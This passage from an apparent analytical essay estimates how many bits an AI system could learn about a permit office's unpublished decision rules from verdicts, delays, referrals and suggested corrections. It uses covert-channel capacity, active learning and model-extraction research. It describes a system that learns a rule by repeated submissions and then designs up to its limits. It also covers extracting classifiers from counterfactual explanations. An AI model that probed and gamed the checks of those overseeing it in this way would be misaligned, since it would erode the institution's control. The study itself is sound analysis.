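The two readings are easier to reconcile once counteroffers are separated from rejections. Fong and Waisman study delays before counteroffers. In the large dataset that Cotet and colleagues used, counteroffers, like acceptances, came faster after better offers. The median counteroffer took 1.46 hours after a poor offer and 0.54 hours after a good one. Cotet and colleagues did not find this pattern for counteroffers in their own trading-card offers. Rejections in the large dataset showed the opposite pattern, with slow ones tending to follow fairly good offers. A system that treated every long wait as a near miss would often be wrong, and it would need to know the type of answer to interpret the wait.

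### From a single seller to an office

Even when one person makes the decision, as is usual for eBay sellers, most of the delay has little to do with the offer. The median rejection time differed by half an hour between the worst offers and fairly good ones, but 23% of rejections took more than eight hours. To fit these times, Cotet and colleagues had to extend the drift-diffusion model to allow for interruptions such as sleep and work. For 89% of sellers, the best version of the model took the time of day into account.

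Queues, staff shortages, holidays and the need for several signatures also lengthen an office's waits. A wait can reveal how close a case was to the boundary only where somebody has to use judgement, and an office may apply rules that need none. On eBay, 38% of sellers set limits above which the site automatically accepts an offer or below which it rejects one, and these answers come at once, however close the offer was to the limit. If the permit office looks up the span limit in a table, it can likewise reject a 26-metre bridge as quickly as a 40-metre one.

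How much it reveals depends on the share of the variation in delay that reflects the merits of the file, meaning here its distance from the boundary. If the delay and the merits are jointly Gaussian (both follow bell curves and are linearly related), and s is that share, then

I = −½ log₂(1 − s)

| Share of the variance in delay that reflects the merits | Bits per wait | Bits in 50 waits |
|---|---|---|
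| 1% | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25 |

Waiting times rarely follow a bell curve, because a few files take very long. The logarithms of the waits often come closer, and using them does not change the mutual information. The last column assumes the files are unrelated to one another. At a share of 10%, a year of waits at the permit office would carry about 4 bits about how close the files came, compared with at most 36 bits from the verdicts. No survey of offices gives a typical share, but delays have so many other causes that 10% seems more plausible than 50%.

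A system can improve on these figures by comparing waits. When the merits account for 10% of the variance, nine waits for nearly identical designs together provide half a bit about them, as much as a single wait would if the merits accounted for 50%, provided that the accidental delays are independent. Delays that affect all the files don't average out, but a system may be able to subtract them. Suppose the merits account for 10% of the variance, a shared backlog for 60% and accidental delays to single files for 30%. If the system knew the backlog exactly, the merits would account for a quarter of the remaining variance, and each wait would provide 0.21 bits about them instead of 0.08. The permit office always has five of the system's files under review, so the system can estimate the backlog for one file from the progress of the other four.

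### Workload, procedure and strategy

The part of a delay that is unrelated to the merits carries information about the office. In the example above, where a backlog accounts for 60% of the variance, each wait carries 0.66 bits about the backlog, more than eight times as much as it carries about the merits. Most of this information repeats from one wait to the next because a backlog changes slowly. But over a few years a system could learn which months are busy, when staff take their holidays and how long a second signature takes. An unusually long wait for one file might show that the office had referred it for manual review.

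*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a deadline for reviewing a drug, its decisions cluster just before the deadline. If 90% of an office's decisions came in the week of the deadline, knowing whether a decision came in that week would provide at most 0.47 bits of information on average, and much of that might concern the office's procedures rather than the file. An early decision would be more revealing, because it would be rare and the deadline could not explain it.

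The calendar can affect the quality of a decision as well as its date. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, describes a rush of drug approvals at the ends of months and years. It gives a rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews, although the benefit to patients of getting the drugs could not be observed. If the pattern is real, a quick approval in late December is weak evidence that the application was strong and better evidence that the office checks less carefully at that time of year.

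Outside pressure can also make a wait harder to interpret. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models approvals, licences and permits as decisions by a regulator that keeps learning about a product and must choose when to stop, under political pressure that varies from case to case. This resembles the drift-diffusion model, with the office in place of the reviewer. If pressure lowers the barrier, approval comes sooner, and the applicant can't tell from the date whether the cause was a strong file or political pressure.

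Institutions can also delay on purpose. Potter, a political scientist, describes American agencies that "slow-roll" some regulations and "fast-track" others, and notes that people usually blame delays on procedural hurdles or incompetence. A permit office could likewise delay applications from a firm it wanted to discourage. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that slowing down is easier than speeding up because it does not cause mistakes, though the other side may leave. They also suggest that an employer that wants to hide its interest in a candidate could announce in advance when it will decide. An office could similarly answer on fixed dates.

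An office can hide how long it deliberated by adding a random delay to every file. But if it adds a month only to files from applicants it dislikes, the extra month reveals the dislike to anyone who can compare applicants. A system that sees only its own transcript can't make that comparison, so it can't tell whether an extra month came from hostility or backlog. It can if the office publishes average waiting times for all applicants.

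## Referrals, reasons and suggested corrections

Besides approving or rejecting files, institutions often refer them for review, give reasons and suggest changes. An office with k distinguishable answers can convey at most log₂ k bits per answer on average. Three answers allow about 1.58 bits, and a form with 32 standard rejection codes allows 5.

Suppose the permit office puts one of 32 codes on each rejection. Its verdicts still carry at most 36 bits a year, and the codes on its 10 rejections can add at most 50 more, or 5 bits each. In practice some codes are more common than others, so they carry less. If half the rejections cite the same code and the rest are spread evenly over the other 31, a code carries about 3.5 bits on average. But if the reviewer can tick any combination of the 32 codes, the form has 2³² possible answers and the maximum rises from 5 to 32 bits per rejection.

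This kind of maximum is not useful for free text. A letter of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could in principle carry almost 1,000 bits, far more than the 2.32 bits needed to identify which of five span limits the office applies. The practical limits are how much there is to know about the office and how much of that the reviewer includes.

### Stated reasons

A reason can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options for each. It measures difficulty by, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which each could still teach the learner something new. The table applies the paper's results to a design with five choices and ten options for each, where the office accepts only one combination.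 The figures leave out constant factors.

| What the office reveals | Difficulty grows with | Five choices, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole design is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which choice is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong choice should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct design | Constant | 1 |

If the office names the first wrong choice, the learner can work out the correct choices one at a time. A random design is almost certain to be rejected, so a verdict alone provides only 0.0002 bits of information. Naming the first wrong choice raises that to 0.52 bits. Most of the gain comes from the answer being less predictable, since the number of possible answers grows only from two to six.

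A reason that names an important factor without giving a threshold may be much less useful. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to copy classifiers, programs that sort records into categories, by querying them. Some classifiers also reported which features had mattered most, and the copier used this to decide which features to vary next. Across 30 combinations of dataset and classifier, the copies agreed with the originals 0.16 percentage points less often, on average, than when the copier chose features at random, a difference well within the margin of error.

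Some explanations also included cut-off values, which raised agreement by up to 41 points. These values were quartiles of background data, and copiers usually did as well with quartiles from their own data. The cut-offs helped copiers choose queries but gave them no information about the classifier itself. A permit office's thresholds, by contrast, are part of its rule. A system that already suspected the span was the problem learns little from "Rejected: span", but it learns the limit from "spans over 25 metres need a central pier".

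### Referred for further review

How much a referral reveals depends on how the institution chooses which files to refer. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that scores each transaction's risk from 0 to 1 and accepts those below an unpublished threshold. The filter may refer 30% of transactions for review, choosing them by lottery or taking those closest to the threshold.

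Suppose a learner considers all thresholds equally likely and submits a transaction that scores 0.5. Under the lottery, a referral reveals nothing about the threshold, and the answer carries 0.70 bits on average. If the filter instead refers everything within 0.15 of the threshold, a referral shows that the threshold is between 0.35 and 0.65. An acceptance shows that it is at least 0.65, and a rejection shows that it is at most 0.35. The three answers are as likely as before, but the answer now carries 1.58 bits on average.

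Gaikwad extends the comparison to rules with many features. The learner wants a copy of the rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of ordinary files. In the worst case, the number of submissions it needs grows like

- d/ε if referrals are random
- d log(1/ε) if the institution refers borderline files

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures how flexible the possible rules are. It is the largest number of files for which every possible combination of approvals and rejections is produced by some rule in the class. For a single span limit, d is 1, because no such limit approves a 30-metre bridge and rejects a 20-metre one. For rules that compare a weighted sum of p features with a threshold, d is p + 1. If d is 10 and ε is 1%, the two expressions give 1,000 and about 66, again without constant factors.

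The gap disappears when approvals and rejections are enough to home in on the boundary. In the fraud example, a learner that can choose its transactions can halve the range of possible thresholds with each verdict, and seven verdicts narrow it to less than 1%. If the lottery refers a transaction, the learner just submits it again. The gap also disappears for weighted-sum rules when the files follow a bell curve or a similarly regular distribution. (The disagreement coefficient measures how well plain verdicts narrow down the boundary.)

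The gap may be smaller than the formulas suggest, even in harder cases. In Gaikwad's proof for borderline referrals, the learner chooses its own files, and each approval or rejection halves the range it has to search. A referral only ends the search early. The same search should work if each file has a 30% chance of being referred at random, with about 1.4 times as many submissions. The proof for random referrals gets d/ε by treating informative files as rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how freely the learner can choose its files.

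A wide band of referrals can also limit what the learner finds out. Once it knows the fraud threshold to within 0.15, many further queries will produce more referrals. It could look for the edge of the band and infer the threshold from it, but only if the edge is sharp and the learner knows the band's width.

Referrals help more when verdicts are unreliable near the boundary. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies reviewers who make more mistakes on borderline cases and refer more of them. The paper's algorithm repeatedly submits files at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the range that contains the boundary. If referrals are significantly rarer at the one-quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the bottom quarter and repeats the test on the rest.

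Suppose that, at a small distance Δ from the boundary, a reviewer decides a file with probability √Δ and otherwise refers it, and that the reviewer's decisions beat a coin toss by a margin proportional to Δ. An earlier algorithm needs about 316 times as many submissions to locate the boundary ten times as precisely. The algorithm by Yan and colleagues needs only about three times as many, because it can use the referral rate to locate the boundary even when the verdicts are close to random. It loses this advantage if the referral rate is flat around the boundary.

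A referral also means there is no verdict in a case where one might have been most useful. In experiments in *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), a labeller declined to judge the examples closest to the boundary, which made learning harder. The paper's algorithms beat the baselines only when the labeller declined between 20% and 40% of examples. A permit office, however, usually decides a referred file eventually, so its applicants get both the referral and the verdict.

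### Applicants who already know the rule

An institution may refer borderline files to stop people from exploiting a rule they already know. A fraudster who knows the threshold wants to submit the riskiest transaction that will still pass. If the filter refers everything near the threshold, it won't automatically accept any such transaction. With a lottery that stops 30% of attempts, the fraudster needs only 1.4 attempts on average to get one through.

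Gaikwad simulated such attackers on two tasks, allowing up to 50 attempts in each of 200 trials. The attackers always succeeded when the system referred nothing or referred a random 30% of all queries, and never succeeded when it referred all borderline cases. This policy stops people who know the rule, but it can also help others learn it.

Mixing the two policies doesn't resolve this. If the filter uses the lottery for half of its answers and refers borderline cases in the other half, the fraudster needs about 2.9 attempts. By Gaikwad's formula, a learner needs only about twice as many submissions as when nearly all referrals are borderline. In the worst case, the learner needs nearly as many submissions as under a pure lottery only when the filter uses the lottery for all but a share ε of its answers. An AI system that deals with the same office for years could pose both problems, first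 learning the rule and then designing up to its limits.

### "This would have been approved if"

Some answers tell the applicant what to change. In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a rejected bridge, it is the most similar bridge the office would have approved.

Gaikwad tested the effect of such corrections by copying classifiers on seven tasks involving survey data, images and text. To reduce disagreement with the original classifier to 2%, a copier that received corrections needed about 5 times fewer queries on the easiest tasks, and 200 times fewer on two text tasks, than one that sent random queries and received only verdicts. The table shows how often the copy and the original disagreed on one task, predicting income.

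| Queries | Random queries, verdicts only | Chosen queries, verdicts only | Random queries, verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

These results support the claim about corrections but don't test how much referrals help a learner, because a correction contains far more information than a referral.

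Gaikwad's copier used the corrections only as extra training examples, and it could have done much better still. All seven classifiers used linear rules, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and the corrections were exact. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this situation a single correction can reveal the entire rule.

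To see how one correction can be enough, suppose an office scores each bridge for stiffness and drainage and approves it if

3 × stiffness + 4 × drainage ≥ 40

A bridge that scores 1 for stiffness and 3 for drainage gets 15 and fails. If the office measures the size of a change as straight-line distance on a graph of the two scores, the nearest design it would approve scores 4 and 7. The two scores rise by 3 and 4, which matches the weights in the rule. The boundary is the line through (4, 7) at right angles to that change, so the system can predict which designs would pass.

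In general, if x is the list of scores, a the weights and b the threshold, the corrected design is

x′ = x + ((b − a·x) / |a|²) a

The change is always a multiple of a. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves the rule unchanged, so the direction of the change and one point on the boundary are enough to determine the rule.

This works because all points at a given straight-line distance from the rejected design form a circle. As the circle grows, it first touches the boundary at the corrected design, and only one line can touch a circle at a given point without crossing it. Otto and colleagues show that the same argument works for any smooth distance measure if the learner knows which measure the office uses.

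The argument fails for polyhedral measures of distance, where the points at a given distance form a shape with corners. If the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each score, that shape is a diamond. The smallest change in the example is then to raise drainage alone, from 3 to 9.25. The diamond touches the boundary at a corner, and lines with many different slopes could touch it there. The system therefore learns one point on the boundary and learns that drainage counts at least as much as stiffness, but it can't tell how much more.

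A second correction determines the boundary. A bridge that scores 5 and 3 would need a drainage score of 6.25, so the boundary is the line through (1, 9.25) and (5, 6.25). With p features, the system needs p suitable points on the boundary. Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally takes p + 1 corrections. It uses the first to find the direction in which corrections move a design, then chooses the remaining submissions so that none is redundant.

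One correction can replace so many verdicts because it contains several numbers. A correction that gives ten features to one part in a thousand can carry up to 100 bits, as much as almost three years of verdicts from the permit office. If each correction includes a safety margin and the system knows its size, the system can still learn the rule from one correction and one ordinary verdict under a smooth measure.

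Other kinds of rule are also vulnerable. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, exact nearest corrections revealed an entire decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that resembles a written building code more closely than a weighted sum does. In another, the explanations showed how sensitive the output was to each input. A copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 such answers, but needed 1,000 when the answers gave only the label. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, because the risk also depends on what the attacker already knows.

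### Comments from real reviewers

Human reviewers rarely give corrections as precise as these. Otto and colleagues assume that each correction is the smallest possible and that applicants can change every feature by any amount. A real reviewer is more likely to suggest a change that will certainly be enough. In the earlier example, the reviewer might tell the applicant to raise the drainage score from 3 to 10, when 9.25 would do.

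That comment no longer reveals the weights, but it does show that the boundary is between 3 and 10 for a bridge with that stiffness. With three more well-chosen submissions, the system would locate it to within one point. An imprecise correction can therefore narrow the search, after which the system can locate the boundary more closely from verdicts alone.

Comments are also often incomplete. The City of Portland's *Building Permit Review Audit* reports that more than 80% of standard building permit plans required corrections. Most plans went through several rounds, which suggests that either the comments or the applicants' changes were often inadequate. If the permit office had the same correction rate, it would return at least 40 of its 50 files a year with comments, and a system could easily learn more from those letters than from the final decisions.

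Large offices also divide reviews among teams. Portland has 17 possible types of plan review, and City of Seattle records show that several teams can each send corrections on the same application. If 17 teams each state whether they object, their answers can carry up to 17 bits of information, and the applicant can study each team's rule separately. Applicants may still have trouble interpreting reviewers' comments. Auditors for the City of San José found that staff did not consistently meet with customers to discuss them.

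Inconsistent comments carry less information than consistent ones, but they can still carry more than a yes-or-no verdict. If a reviewer picks the right one of 32 rejection codes 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, each code can still carry 2.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no verdict. Inconsistency can also be something to learn about an institution. An older audit for the City of Sacramento found persistent permitting practices that disregarded or circumvented state building laws and city codes. A system could not have learned about those practices by reading those laws and codes.

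Misleading reasons are a bigger problem for the learner than random mistakes. Xu, Nie and colleagues prove guarantees that allow for noisy feedback, but they require the true rule to fit the feedback, on average, at least as well as any other rule does. That condition can hold when a reviewer sometimes ticks the wrong box, but it fails when a reviewer dislikes arches and always blames the drainage, even where the law requires the office to give reasons. A system that trusted the rejection letters would keep improving its drains, and it would discover the real objection only by noticing that well-drained arches were still rejected.

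## How many bits a month the channel can carry

A verdict from the permit office can carry most of a bit of information, and a letter of comments can carry much more, but the system waits a month or two for either. How fast it learns depends on the information in each answer divided by the time the answer takes.

### Measuring leaks in computers

Computer security researchers developed this calculation to judge how dangerous a covert channel was. Lampson had noted that, with suitable coding, a message could get through such a channel reliably even if the signal was very faint, though perhaps very slowly. Later models for finding such leaks showed whether information could flow from one user to another, but not how fast.

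In 1987 Millen proposed measuring a channel by its Shannon capacity. He also warned that a channel can carry many bits per observation but almost none per second if the spy looks very rarely.

The US Department of Defense also used this measurement when rating the security of computer systems. Its criteria, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. Developers who wanted one of the higher ratings had to estimate how fast their systems could leak information.

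### Answers of unequal length

The calculation is easy when every answer takes the same time. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each worth 5 bits, which carries 50 bits a second at ten symbols a second. The permit office is more like a telegraph, in which a dash takes longer than a dot. For the telegraph, Shannon counted the different messages that fit into a given time.

The same count works for one of the five places that the system's files occupy at the permit office. Suppose for now that approvals take exactly one month and rejections exactly two. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of verdicts that exactly fill t months. The last verdict in a sequence is either an approval, which took up the final month, or a rejection, which took up the final two. Therefore

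N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

Two sequences fill two months (two approvals or one rejection), three fill three months, five fill four, and 233 fill a year. In the long run the number grows by a constant factor X each month. Putting Xᵗ in place of N(t) and dividing by Xᵗ gives

X⁻¹ + X⁻² = 1

The positive solution is X = 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is log₂ X, or 0.694 bits a month. For any set of answers that take times t₁, t₂ and so on, and can follow one another in any order, the capacity C is the solution of

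Σ 2^(−C tᵢ) = 1

Each term in the sum is also the probability of that answer when the channel runs at full capacity. For the permit office, the terms are 61.8% for approvals and 38.2% for rejections. At those rates, an approval takes one month and carries 0.694 bits of surprise, while a rejection takes two months and carries twice as much, so both carry the same amount per month. At the office's actual approval rate of 80%, an approval carries 0.32 bits per month and a rejection carries 1.16. An official who wanted to send as much information as possible would therefore reject more often.

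If the approval rate is p, the average file takes 2 − p months, so verdicts carry at most H(p) / (2 − p) bits a month, where H(p) is the entropy of one verdict in bits.

| Approval rate | Verdicts a year, five places | Bits a month, one place | Bits a year, five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33 | 0.40 | 24 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.67 | 40 |
| 62% | 43 | 0.694 | 42 |
| 80% | 50 | 0.60 | 36 |
| 95% | 57 | 0.27 | 16 |
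| 99% | 59 | 0.08 | 5 |

The 80% row gives the same 36 bits a year as before. An office that approved only 20% of files would give as much information per verdict but a third less per year, because it would spend most of its time on slow rejections.

Here, the channel comes within 4% of its capacity when approvals and rejections are equally likely. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, notes that some earlier estimates assumed equally likely answers, and that this assumption fails when one answer takes much longer than the other. If rejections took 30 months instead of two, the channel would reach capacity at an approval rate of 92%, and at 50% it would carry only about half as much.

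Millen studied a computer channel with the same two durations, where a reply takes one clock tick if the sender does nothing and two if the sender interferes. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, added random delays to this channel and compared two kinds of receiver. One asks a new question every two ticks, and the other asks again as soon as it has its answer. Without the random delays, the first gets at most 0.5 bits a tick and the second 0.694. An applicant who refilled each place at the permit office only every two months would similarly get at most 22 bits a year instead of 36.

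### Mistakes that also cost time

An office that sometimes refuses good designs but never passes bad ones is a Z-channel, and its mistakes can also delay the answer. Moskowitz and colleagues worked out the capacity of this timed Z-channel. In one of their examples, a computer serves two queues in turn, and the receiver's job takes twice as long if the sender has also submitted one. A third user who submits a job at the wrong moment causes the same delay by accident.

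For the permit office, the calculation needs three figures:

- the time an approval takes, t₁
- the time a rejection takes, t₂
- the probability q that the office refuses a design that meets its rule

Let p = 1 − q. If a share u of designs meet the rule, the information per month is

[H(up) − u H(p)] / [t₁ up + t₂ (1 − up)]

The top line is the information in one verdict, and the bottom line is the average wait. Finding the largest value normally means trying different values of u. Moskowitz and colleagues prove that there is a shortcut. The capacity is log₂ w, where w is the positive root of a trinomial (an equation with three terms):

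w^(−t₂) + p q^(q/p) w^(−t₁) = 1

When q is zero, the multiplier p q^(q/p) equals 1, and the equation becomes Shannon's. Mistakes make the multiplier smaller, so approvals count for less.

Suppose the office wrongly refuses one good design in ten. The multiplier is then 0.9 × 0.1^(1/9), or 0.697. With waits of one and two months, the equation becomes w² − 0.697w − 1 = 0. Its positive root is 1.407, so the capacity is 0.493 bits a month.

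| Good designs wrongly refused | Capacity, bits a month | Share of designs that meet the rule at capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.694 | 62% |
| 10% | 0.493 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.381 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.180 | 44% |
| 90% | 0.028 | 38% |

The last column falls slowly and never drops below 1/e, or 37%. Even if the office refused nearly every good design, a sender trying to get a message through would still have to use good designs more than a third of the time.

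An error rate of 10% reduces the channel's capacity by 29%, but it reduces the information in the permit office's verdicts by more than half, from 36 bits a year to 15 if the office still approves 80% of files. The verdicts lose more because the permit office has no willing sender who could adjust the mix of designs to suit the noise, and wrongful refusals make up nearly half of all its rejections.

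### Finer clocks and slower clerks

The calculations so far allow only two waiting times. Suppose instead that an official can send a message by answering on any day from the 30th to the 60th. Shannon's equation then has 31 terms, one for each day, and gives a capacity of 3.5 bits a month for one place, five times as much as approvals and rejections alone. Halving the smallest time difference that the receiver can detect adds at most one bit per answer. In theory, a perfect clock would make the capacity infinite.

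Random delays prevent this. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) analysed a sender who chooses when to put jobs into a queue, and a receiver who sees only when the jobs come out. The time each job takes to process is random and blurs the sender's timing. The capacity is lowest when processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time a job has already taken gives no hint of how much longer it will take. For a given average, this distribution has the greatest entropy and so makes the most noise. Even then, the queue can carry 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average processing time. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

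An official is in a slightly different position, since the applicant decides when files come in. Ferrante, Quek and Win, in *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, consider someone who passes on another person's packets and can delay them, but can't change their order or contents. When normal processing times are exponential, the capacity has the same form as in the original problem:

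λ log₂(μ / λ)

Here λ is the number of packets that leave per year, and μ is the number that could leave if nobody delayed them on purpose and the queue never emptied.

Suppose one clerk posts all 50 of the permit office's verdicts. If posting a letter takes a day on average, deliberate delays could convey up to 143 bits a year. If it takes six days, they could convey only up to 14, because the clerk is busy most of the time and the random delays are longer. A more precise clock wouldn't raise either figure, since both are calculated for a receiver who knows exactly when each letter leaves.

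The receiver does not need an accurate model of the clerk's delays. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) prove in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* that a decoder designed for exponential delays can still receive 0.53 bits per average processing time when the delays have a different distribution, as long as the sender knows that distribution. Telling the sender when each job leaves does not raise the capacity if processing times are exponential, but Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017) show in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* that it can for other distributions, such as processing times spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

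Aptel and Tchamkerten also restate a formula for packets that carry information in both their contents and their timing. At a given rate of departures, the two amounts of information add. With the six-day clerk, the permit office's verdicts could carry 36 bits a year and their dates another 14, for a total of 50.

These figures assume that someone times letters deliberately to send a message. Delays in ordinary work carry much less information about the files, roughly 4 bits a year if the files' merits account for 10% of the variation in delay.

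### One bit a second

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, classes covert channel rates in a secure computer as high above 100 bits a second and acceptable in most settings below 1 bit a second. It also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The permit office gives 36 bits a year, or about one bit every ten days. That is nearly a million times slower than 1 bit a second, the acceptable rate for a covert channel under the guideline.

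The guideline's figures were based on the computers of the time. Many terminals ran at about 100 bits a second, and it seemed wrong to call a machine secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could print it. The lower figure was a compromise, because slow channels were built deep into many systems and closing them could be expensive or slow the machine down. Neither figure depends on how long the secret is.

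Millen objects in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the most valuable secret on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit a second, the key would leak in about eight and a half minutes. The permit office would take 14 years to reveal 512 bits, but an office's rules can be far shorter than an encryption key, so they could be revealed much sooner.

The unpublished span limit contains only 2.32 bits. A system could learn it in a month by submitting four otherwise sound bridges together, with spans of 24, 29, 34 and 39 metres. If the limit were 30 metres, approvals for the two shorter bridges would arrive at the end of the month. Any bridge without an approval by then must be too long, so the system would not have to wait for the rejections.

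Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use an extreme example to show why capacity is a poor guide to whether a channel can leak a short secret. Their channel takes one tick to send the first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and keeps doubling. Its capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run average and the channel keeps slowing down, but it still sends its first four bits without error in 15 ticks. They propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

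*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* divides systems in a similar way. Some become insecure once a small, fixed amount of information leaks, and others only when information leaks fast enough. An office that wants to hide a span limit is in the first group. A limit in bits per month could be more useful to an office that wants to protect a constantly changing stream of confidential files.

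### When nobody is sending

Permit officials don't know they are sending the system information, so they don't adjust the approval rate to 62% to help it learn. They also don't encode their decisions to overcome noise, as a covert sender can, although the system can create some repetition by submitting similar designs again.

Capacity also assumes that there is always new information to send, but an office's rule may stay the same for years. The leakage can never exceed the entropy of what the office is hiding. If the rule consists of 20 independent yes-or-no choices, each equally likely to be yes or no, there are only 20 bits to learn. At 42 bits a year, the channel could carry all 20 in about six months. After that, capacity no longer limits how much of the rule the system could have learned, even if the system has learned very little.

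What the system learns also depends on what it submits. An applicant can use each answer to choose its next submission, whereas a covert receiver mostly waits for the sender's next symbol.

None of these differences lets the system exceed the ceiling. The proof is another count of possible histories. After exactly a year, each of the five places has one of 377 possible histories: 233 in which a verdict has just arrived, and 144 in which a file is halfway to a rejection. If the system's method of choosing submissions is fixed in advance, the histories of the five places determine everything it will submit and see. This holds however clever the method is, and even if it responds to every verdict. There are 377⁵ combinations, so the transcript can distinguish at most 377⁵ rules, which is 42.8 bits. (This is slightly more than a year at full capacity because capacity is a long-run average.) Choosing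 submissions at random doesn't help, because the same count applies to each set of random choices, and the choices contain no information about the office.

Mistakes by the office can only lower the total, but answers such as written comments or waits that vary by the day can raise it, because they create more possible histories to count. The ceiling applies to one set of five places, and systems that pool their transcripts can learn from all of them.

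The ceiling is most useful when the secret is long. Suppose the permit office has an internal manual that contains 50,000 bits the system could not have guessed. Learning all of it from approvals and rejections would take at least 1,200 years. For a 20-bit rule, the ceiling implies only that learning all of it will take more than a few months. Whether it takes one year or ten depends on how well the system can choose bridges that split the remaining possibilities evenly.

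## How many submissions it takes to learn a decision rule

The number of submissions that a system needs depends first on how many rules the office might be applying. Suppose there are N of them, all equally likely. A system that finds out which one applies removes log₂ N bits of uncertainty. If a verdict carries at most b bits on average, the number of verdicts n must satisfy

n ≥ log₂ N / b

This is the counting bound. The proof applies the chain rule to the office's rule R and the verdicts Y₁ to Yₙ:

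log₂ N = I(R; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = Σ I(R; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁) ≤ nb

The first equality holds because the system ends with no uncertainty about R. Each term in the sum is the information one verdict adds to the earlier ones, and none exceeds b. The system may choose each submission based on earlier verdicts, but choosing gives it no new information about the office. If some rules are more likely than others, the entropy of R replaces log₂ N and the bound falls.

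Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta (2014) apply this reasoning in *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* to programs that look for the minimum of an unknown function by asking about one point at a time. They show that if the answers carry little information on average, a program must ask many questions, even if it is allowed to be wrong sometimes.

### Learners that may be wrong

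If the system may name the wrong rule with probability e, Fano's inequality reduces the number of verdicts it needs to

n ≥ [log₂ N − H₂(e) − e log₂(N − 1)] / b

*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) uses the same step to calculate the fewest measurements an attacker needs to reach a given success rate against an encryption device.

Tolerating errors can reduce the number of verdicts needed by less than Fano's inequality suggests. With 1,000 possible rules and error-free verdicts, identifying the rule with certainty takes at least 10 verdicts. Being right half the time takes at least nine, though Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only four. Nine verdicts can form 512 sequences, and the system can name only one rule after each, so it is right about at most 512 of the 1,000 rules. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026), a paper on recovering backdoors (hidden triggers) by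 asking questions, uses this tighter counting argument. Fano's inequality is more useful when the verdicts contain mistakes.

### A numerical limit

Suppose the office approves any sound bridge up to a certain span, and the system must locate that limit to within one part in 1,000 of the possible range. That takes 9.97 bits of information, so the system needs at least 10 verdicts.

Bisection, the halving method from the fraud example, achieves this. The system always submits a bridge whose span is in the middle of the remaining range, and ten verdicts reduce 1,000 intervals to one. Each verdict carries almost a full bit because approval and rejection are about equally likely. A seller looking for the highest price a buyer will pay can search the same way.

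If clerical mistakes reverse 10% of verdicts, each verdict carries at most 0.53 bits. Getting 9.97 bits then takes at least 19 verdicts, and no number of verdicts gives complete certainty. A simple remedy is to ask each question five times and follow the majority, which takes 50 verdicts and finds the right interval 92% of the time. By Fano's inequality, any method with that success rate needs at least 17 verdicts.

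Repetition works only if the mistakes are independent. If a reviewer always misreads a certain kind of drawing, sending the same drawing again produces the same mistake.

The search takes far longer when verdicts are barely better than chance, because the information in a verdict shrinks with the square of its advantage over a coin toss. If there are ten possible limits and each verdict is right 51.25% of the time, a verdict carries 0.00045 bits of information, and identifying the limit correctly 75% of the time takes at least 3,800 verdicts. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the number of verdicts needed grows at least as fast as M² log M when there are M possible limits and the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

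### Three unacceptable features

Now suppose the office objects to three of 100 possible design features, such as a particular steel or type of joint, and rejects any bridge that includes any of them. The system knows there are three but not which ones. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features from 100, and log₂ 161,700 is about 17.3, so the system needs at least 18 verdicts.

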